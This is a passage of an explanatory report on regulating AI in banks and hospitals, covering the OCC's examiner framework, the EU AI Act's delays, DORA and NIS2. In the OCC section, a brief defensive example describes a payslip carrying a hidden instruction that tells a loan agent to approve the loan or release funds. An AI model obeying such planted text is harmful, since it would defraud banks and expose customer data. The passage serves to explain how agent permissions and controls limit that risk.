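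An examiner who finds that the invented bank never validated its loan model therefore cannot criticise it for departing from the guidance. The examiner has to show that lending $2 billion through an untested model is unsafe or breaks another law. That may be easy in an extreme case, but it is harder if the bank tested the model badly and the loans have not yet gone bad.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking.

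The third limit is the exclusion of generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Other machine learning stays in scope. Lending software increasingly mixes the two kinds, which makes the boundary awkward:

| Software | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
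| Machine learning model that estimates an applicant's risk of default | Covered |
| Fixed rule that rejects incomplete applications | Not a model |
| Language model that reads bank statements and passes the applicant's income to the credit model | Excluded, but the quality of the credit model's inputs is covered |
| AI agent that collects documents, makes the decision and pays out the loan | Excluded |

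In the third row, the language model might read a monthly income of $4,000 as $40,000. The credit model would then correctly calculate a score from the wrong income, and a validator who followed SR 26-2 should catch the error by checking the inputs. In the last row, there may be no conventional model, in which case the guidance does not cover the system with the most power over the customer's loan and the bank's money.

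The American Banker article points out that SR 11-7 governed individual models, whereas agents often work in chains, where one agent's output is the next one's input. It cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Banks may also find it harder to insure the risk, because since 1 January standard policy wording has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

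### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), also called Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as in the FBI's December warning, so even a basic customer service chatbot counts. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other kinds of AI. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI and plans to update it regularly.

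The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical agent that processes loan applications.

| Pillar | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Collect documents and recommend a decision, but never pay out a loan |
| Risk | What follows if it goes wrong | Unfair refusals, bad loans or leaked customer data |
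| Control | What prevents wrong actions | A loan officer approves each refusal |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named executive receives error rates every week |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and carries on | Staff can suspend the agent and process applications without it |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Internal auditors test the suspension procedure |

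A bank may sort its AI uses into risk tiers based on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists other factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision.

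This is a better basis for tiers than the type of software. The same language model could draft a letter that a loan officer reads before sending, recommend refusing an applicant, or send $25,000 to a stranger's account. The officer can correct the letter in a minute and the bank can reconsider the refusal, but the bank may never recover the money.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

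Human approval becomes less effective as the number of decisions grows. If the loan agent makes 2,000 recommendations a day, one reviewer working eight hours has about 14 seconds for each. At five minutes each, the bank would need about 21 reviewers. If it can afford only one, that person could do little more than sign off on the recommendations, and the experiments on automation bias in doctors suggest that even an unhurried reviewer will miss some errors. The bank could instead require approval only for refusals and large loans, and monitor the rest. Monitoring works only if the person monitoring can act before the harm is done. At Knight Capital, senior staff watched the firm's positions grow but did not stop the losses.

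For the more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and keep working. Testing matters because a bank can document a fallback without having the staff to run it. If a manual loan decision takes 20 minutes, replacing the agent would take about 83 people. The bank might instead return to its old scoring formula or let applications wait for a few days. Personal loans can usually wait, but a bank that suspends fraud screening for card payments needs a replacement within seconds.

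The OCC also suggests that banks treat an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system or damage it. Suppose a fraudster uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction to approve the loan. If the agent can only write a recommendation, the worst immediate result is a bad recommendation. If it can also change the applicant's bank details and release funds, the fraudster could use hidden instructions to steal money, and if it can open every customer's file, the attack could also cause a data breach. Removing permissions the agent does not need limits the damage even when the bank fails to detect the attack.

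Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. The framework guides only the OCC's own examiners. Its list of things for them to consider narrows the gap that the April guidance left, but a bank can depart from any item on the list without breaking a rule. Most banks will probably read the framework anyway because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it indicates what examiners may look at.

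### What examiners ask

Examiners were asking about AI well before November. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a June Reuters report published in The Daily Record, cites three unnamed people familiar with the examinations. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. One said AI now comes up in every bank examination.

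The questions concern practical matters:

- whether the bank has a "kill switch", and who has the authority to use it
- whether an AI tool can reach or infer data beyond what it is supposed to see
- whether suppliers, and their subcontractors, meet the bank's own security standards
- how the bank would leave a supplier whose system had suffered a breach.

These questions closely resemble the OCC's later framework. At the time, regulators were gathering information and had not told banks what the answers should be. In April they had also announced plans to formally request information about how banks use AI, including agents. Banks have not waited for those answers, and *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

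State regulators have gone further in publishing their questions. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents them, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that the framework includes generative AI, which federal model risk guidance leaves out.

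The playbook matters most for small banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, Pape reports. These include some global institutions, according to CSBS's *Annual Report 2025*, but also small local banks far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. A small bank is likely to buy its AI from a supplier, and a published list gives it specific questions to ask before it signs a contract.

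### The case for flexible guidance

The main argument for flexibility is that the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. The people who spoke to Reuters said formal guidance could be out of date soon after it appeared. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for this reason, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks.

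An unsuitable rule can also do harm. SR 11-7 suited statistical models that give the same answer each time. The American Banker article criticizes the gap but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects. Requiring software to always give the same output for the same input would make sense for a credit score, but it would rule out many language models even for drafting internal emails.

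Flexible guidance also lets supervisors concentrate on the uses that matter. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter supervision of low-risk AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. One of these tools is the power to act against unsafe practices, which applies whether a bank uses a language model or a formula.

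Binding rules do not guarantee good controls either. Knight Capital was subject to the Market Access Rule but had no working limit on its order system.

### The case for an enforceable minimum

Critics reply that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. The American Banker article supports the removal but objects to the lack of a replacement. State attorneys general have also warned Congress about AI in the financial system, and they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue supervisory criticism, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over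 AI Cyber Risks*.

The critics have a strong point about timing, because a general standard such as "unsafe or unsound" is easiest to enforce after something has gone wrong. The SEC used a general duty against Two Sigma only after some clients had lost money. An examiner with a specific rule could have objected to unrestricted access to the parameters years earlier, without proving that anyone would be hurt.

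Other laws set only some of the minimum requirements. Whatever software they use, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. These duties protect individual customers, but they do not require a bank to test an AI agent before releasing it or to be able to stop it. The EU, by contrast, has binding rules on banks' digital resilience.

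The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the argument about speed applies mainly to technical methods. Nobody yet knows the best way to validate a language model that reads payslips, and a rule that prescribed one could soon be outdated. Other requirements would not depend on how the software works, such as listing the AI systems that can refuse a customer or move money, naming a person who may suspend each one, and testing the fallback. Examiners already ask about most of these, so the extra cost to a well-run bank should be small.

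A bank could meet such a rule on paper. The American Banker article notes that Enron had a risk committee. An examiner can get better evidence by asking the bank to suspend its loan agent for an afternoon and seeing whether staff can still process applications.

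## The EU AI Act's requirements for credit scoring and medical devices

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the American guidance for banks, and it sets the same requirements for models that score borrowers and models that read medical scans. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). For a bank with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. The Act became law in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for medical devices.

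### Two routes to high-risk status

The requirements cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, either because of how they are used or because of the product they belong to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the provisions for both.

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws that the Act names, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

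The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. It places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has approved.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores applicants for personal loans | Yes | Listed use |
| Model that scores companies | No | The list covers only individuals |
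| Model that detects card fraud | No | The list makes an exception for financial fraud |
| Life or health insurance pricing | Yes | Listed use |
| Car insurance pricing | No | Not on the list |
| Trading model | No | Not on the list, though the EU's algorithmic trading standard applies |
| Image reader or sepsis alert | Usually | Medical device that needs a notified body |
| Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Listed use, and often a device too |

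The Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out some that can do great harm. It covers a model that decides on €500 loans but not a fraud model that wrongly blocks thousands of cards. The exception for fraud detection spares banks from documenting their defences in detail, but it also means that the duties for high-risk systems do not protect customers from a badly designed fraud model.

A listed system can also be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. A language model that copies an applicant's income from a payslip might qualify, but a credit-scoring model could not, because scoring a person is profiling. The Commission proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they exempt this way. Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, so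 the payslip model would still need a simplified entry in an EU database.

### Duties before and after sale

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, with most of the duties falling on providers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must repeat this work as evidence from use arrives. The risks would include a credit model rejecting a group of applicants who would have repaid, or a model that reads medical scans missing tumours on images from older machines.

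Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the setting where people will use the system, so a manufacturer that trained an image reader only on scans from university hospitals would struggle to justify selling it to small rural ones. To find and correct bias, a provider may exceptionally use sensitive data such as ethnicity, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must delete these data afterwards (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)).

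The system must record events automatically so that someone can later trace what happened. The Act specifies in detail what these logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, so a bank or device maker has to decide which events to record.

The Act requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. The Pakistani experiment with doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness is probably weak protection.

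After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance under a written monitoring plan. It must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines as:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

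Providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if a person dies and within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure.

### What Article 15 leaves to technical standards

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life but sets no number for any of them (full text in the European Commission's *Article 15*). The provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use.

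The provider also chooses which measure to report, so it could state its credit model's AUROC and omit calibration. A technical standard could prevent this by listing the measures that providers must report for each type of system.

Robustness is harder to define. Suppose a manufacturer adds noise to 1,000 test scans and the image reader's sensitivity falls from 92% to 86%. Article 15 does not specify whether 86% is enough, how much noise to add, or whether to also test blurred scans. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that a robustness claim means little unless it states the system, the changed conditions and the minimum acceptable result, and that passing under one kind of change proves nothing about another.

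A review of 2,890 publications produced 43 requirements for auditing robustness, which 128 practitioners then rated. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, covering outside components and suppliers. The practitioners broadly agreed on what an audit should include, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more failures.

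The cybersecurity paragraph lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which seem to include prompt injection. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear whether it covers insiders. An employee who secretly changed a credit model's parameters, as a Two Sigma researcher allegedly did with trading models, would lack authorisation but might not count as a third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

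Another paragraph of the Act covers feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, in systems that "continue to learn" after sale. A bank that retrains its credit model once a year on the loans it approved has much the same problem, but it could argue that its model does not continue to learn because it stays fixed between releases.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to specify the details of these requirements in harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that these meet the requirement. A draft standard on quality management reached public consultation in October 2025. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still gave the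 delay in standards as a reason for postponing the duties.

A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This will not help makers of medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products.

### New dates under the digital omnibus

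The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The final text took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for credit scoring would have started.

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

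The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons. The standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were all behind schedule. Companies would also have had to prove that their systems were "appropriate" before that term was defined, at a higher cost than lawmakers had expected.

The Commission had wanted the duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*). The final law dropped the link to standards and kept the latest dates, which gave companies the longest delay on offer and a fixed date to plan for. If the standards are late again, however, companies will face the same difficulty as in 2026. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring plans, only three months before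 banks need one.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem. Her description of the omnibus is fair, because the main duties for banks and hospitals remain almost unchanged. But her objection supports lighter duties only if the present ones are excessive, and the Equifax and Epic cases suggest that testing, logging and monitoring are worth paying for.

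The opposite objection is that the public waits longer for protection. Some borrowers already have a partial substitute. Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law has let people request human intervention, an explanation and a review when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. These rights help applicants who suspect a mistake, but they do not require the lender to test its model beforehand.

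The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, if the first unit qualifies for the exemption, so does every later unit of the same type and model. If a manufacturer sells its first image reader in July 2028, a hospital could buy an identical one in 2031 that has never had to meet the AI Act's requirements, although device law would still apply.

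The Act exempts systems launched before its deadline unless their design later changes significantly. This spares companies from recertifying working products, but it gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid improvements afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change, so a bank that wanted to stay exempt might keep using an ageing credit model for too long.

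Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley's table applies this deadline to all such systems, but the provision is in a paragraph about systems already in use. A public body that buys a newly designed system in 2029 should therefore not expect the extra time.

### Medical devices under two laws

These duties nearly stopped applying directly to medical devices. Products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's list must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only through further legislation. Medical Device Network reported that Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move the medical device laws to Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules. Its position prevailed, and medical devices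 stayed in Section A, although machinery moved to Section B.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* presents the manufacturers' case against a separate procedure for AI in medical devices. A company that sells AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor its product after sale. Manufacturers argue that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a useful safety check.

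The argument about duplication is stronger on paperwork than on safety. The AI Act sets detailed requirements for training data and automatic logs, which device law does not. The Act also does not require a second assessment, because the notified body that examines the device also checks it against the AI requirements. The omnibus reduces duplication further by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device makers and others can skip an AI Act requirement because product law gives equal or better protection. A shortage of qualified assessors is a greater practical risk. Notified bodies for medical devices can at first assess AI under their existing status if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

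The current arrangement for medical devices may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of device law, after an evaluation found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *Medical devices*). The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B. They would then face high-risk requirements only if the Commission adopted a further act applying specific requirements to them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

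Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026 (Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*). The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members pay for them. The full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026), but the Council must also agree before the rules change. Until then, manufacturers have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether the duties will still apply to them directly.

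### Two compliance files

Suppose a bank builds its own model for personal loans, and a hospital buys software that looks for lung tumours on chest scans. Both systems are new designs that enter use after the relevant dates.

| | Bank's credit model | Hospital's image reader |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The bank | The manufacturer |
| Deployer | The bank | The hospital |
| Who assesses conformity | The bank itself | A notified body, as part of the device assessment |
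| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The bank, before first use | None |
| Who keeps the logs | The bank, with its other regulatory records | The manufacturer and the hospital, each for logs under its control |
| Who reports harm | The bank | The manufacturer, after the hospital informs it |
| Main authority | Financial supervisor | Medical device authority |

The bank's file on the model starts with its purpose, training data and test results. The bank then checks its own work against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the model in the EU database. No outsider has to examine the model before launch. This is the weakest point of the credit rules, because the same organisation builds, profits from and certifies the model. The financial supervisor can ask for the file later. The bank also has to describe which groups the model could harm and how the bank would respond.

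For each credit application, a useful log would record the model version, the value and source of every input, the score, the decision and any staff override. If the model uses a score from a credit bureau, the bureau is probably the provider of a second high-risk system, since establishing a person's credit score is also a listed use.

Suppose a credit bureau repeats Equifax's 2022 fault and sends scores that are too low for three weeks, during which 3,000 people apply to the bank. Because the log records the inputs to each decision, the bank can rerun all 3,000 applications with the corrected scores and find, say, 40 people it should have approved. Without that record, it could not tell which decisions the fault had changed.

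The bank might still not have to report wrongly refused loans under the AI Act, because a refusal is not a health injury or damage to infrastructure and may not count as serious harm to property. The bank would have to report the refusals if they broke a law on fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against an ethnic group. It might not have to report an error that harmed applicants at random, even if the error affected many of them.

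The manufacturer prepares most of the image reader's file. The file must contain the clinical evidence device law requires and the information the AI Act requires on data, logging and robustness, and the notified body reviews both. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained radiologists to oversee the software and monitor how it performs. If the hospital has reason to think the software is dangerous, it must stop using the software and inform the manufacturer and the authority.

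Suppose diagnostic software marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and eight months later another doctor sees that the scan showed a tumour. The hospital informs the manufacturer, which must report a serious incident under device law within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly worsened. To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act requires a separate report for a medical device only when the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights.

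Suppose a hospital finds a tumour eight months after AI software read the patient's scan. An investigator needs to know which version of the software read the scan and what it displayed. The Act requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, so the hospital could have lawfully deleted them two months before anyone found the tumour. Hospitals that use AI to look for slow-growing diseases should keep their logs for years.

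A hospital that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to suggest diagnoses may also become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with it. Under the omnibus, the chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers can easily write that into their standard terms, which would leave the hospital responsible for a model it cannot examine.

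### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

Banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU already have binding duties for technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA covers all their computer systems and does not single out AI.

DORA requires financial firms to notify their supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Suppose a bank discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that a corrupted data feed has made its fraud model block genuine payments, and it classifies the incident as major at 2 p.m. It must notify its supervisor by 6 p.m. It must then submit a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report within a month of the fuller one. DORA covers this fraud model, which the AI Act leaves out, and its first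 deadline is much shorter than the AI Act's 15 days.

DORA applies when an event compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A faulty software release that corrupts credit scores could qualify. A credit model that gradually becomes less accurate because the economy has changed probably would not, since the firm's systems are working as intended.

DORA requires firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions every year. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. In these tests, hired specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. DORA does not specifically require the testers to try prompt injection or altered model parameters, but a bank that relies on AI agents would learn little from a test that left these out.

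In October, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that American and European bank regulators were scrutinising AI agents, cybersecurity safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had already included banks' use of AI in its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028. European supervisors ask questions similar to those of American examiners, but can point to a binding duty if a bank has no tested way of working without its AI agent.

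### Dependence on a few technology suppliers

DORA also addresses a risk that a firm cannot detect by looking only at itself. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance each year of losing its fraud screening for a day. If the banks run separate systems, they would almost never all lose screening on the same day, but if they all rent the same system, this would happen about once a century. Each bank calculates the same 1% risk either way, so none has a reason to worry more when the system is shared.

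A bank might buy its main credit model from one company and its backup from another, then find during an outage that both run on the same cloud service. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. Supervisors can combine the registers to see which companies the whole sector relies on.

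In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities used this information to designate 19 suppliers as critical. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that specialises in developing language models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If banks come to depend on one such model for many tasks, the authorities could add its developer.

The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, demand information and recommend changes. They can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but they cannot force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or stop using the service. A supervisor would hesitate to do this with a cloud company that hosts half the country's payments, because leaving it quickly could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

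### What hospitals have instead

Medium-sized and large hospitals come under the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law for important sectors such as energy, transport and health. Hospitals have no equivalent of DORA. Hospitals covered by NIS2 must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and keep backups and recovery plans. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

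NIS2 is less demanding than DORA in ways that matter for AI. NIS2 does not require hospitals to hire specialists to attack their live systems or to submit a register of technology contracts. It is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. NIS2 covers cloud companies directly, but no European authority is responsible for identifying the suppliers that many hospitals depend on and examining them on the hospitals' behalf.

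Suppose a cloud failure disables the same image-reading software in 50 hospitals. Each hospital may report the outage to its national authority and go back to reading scans without the software. But no one is required to know in advance that the 50 hospitals share this weakness, or to check whether they have enough radiologists to manage without it.
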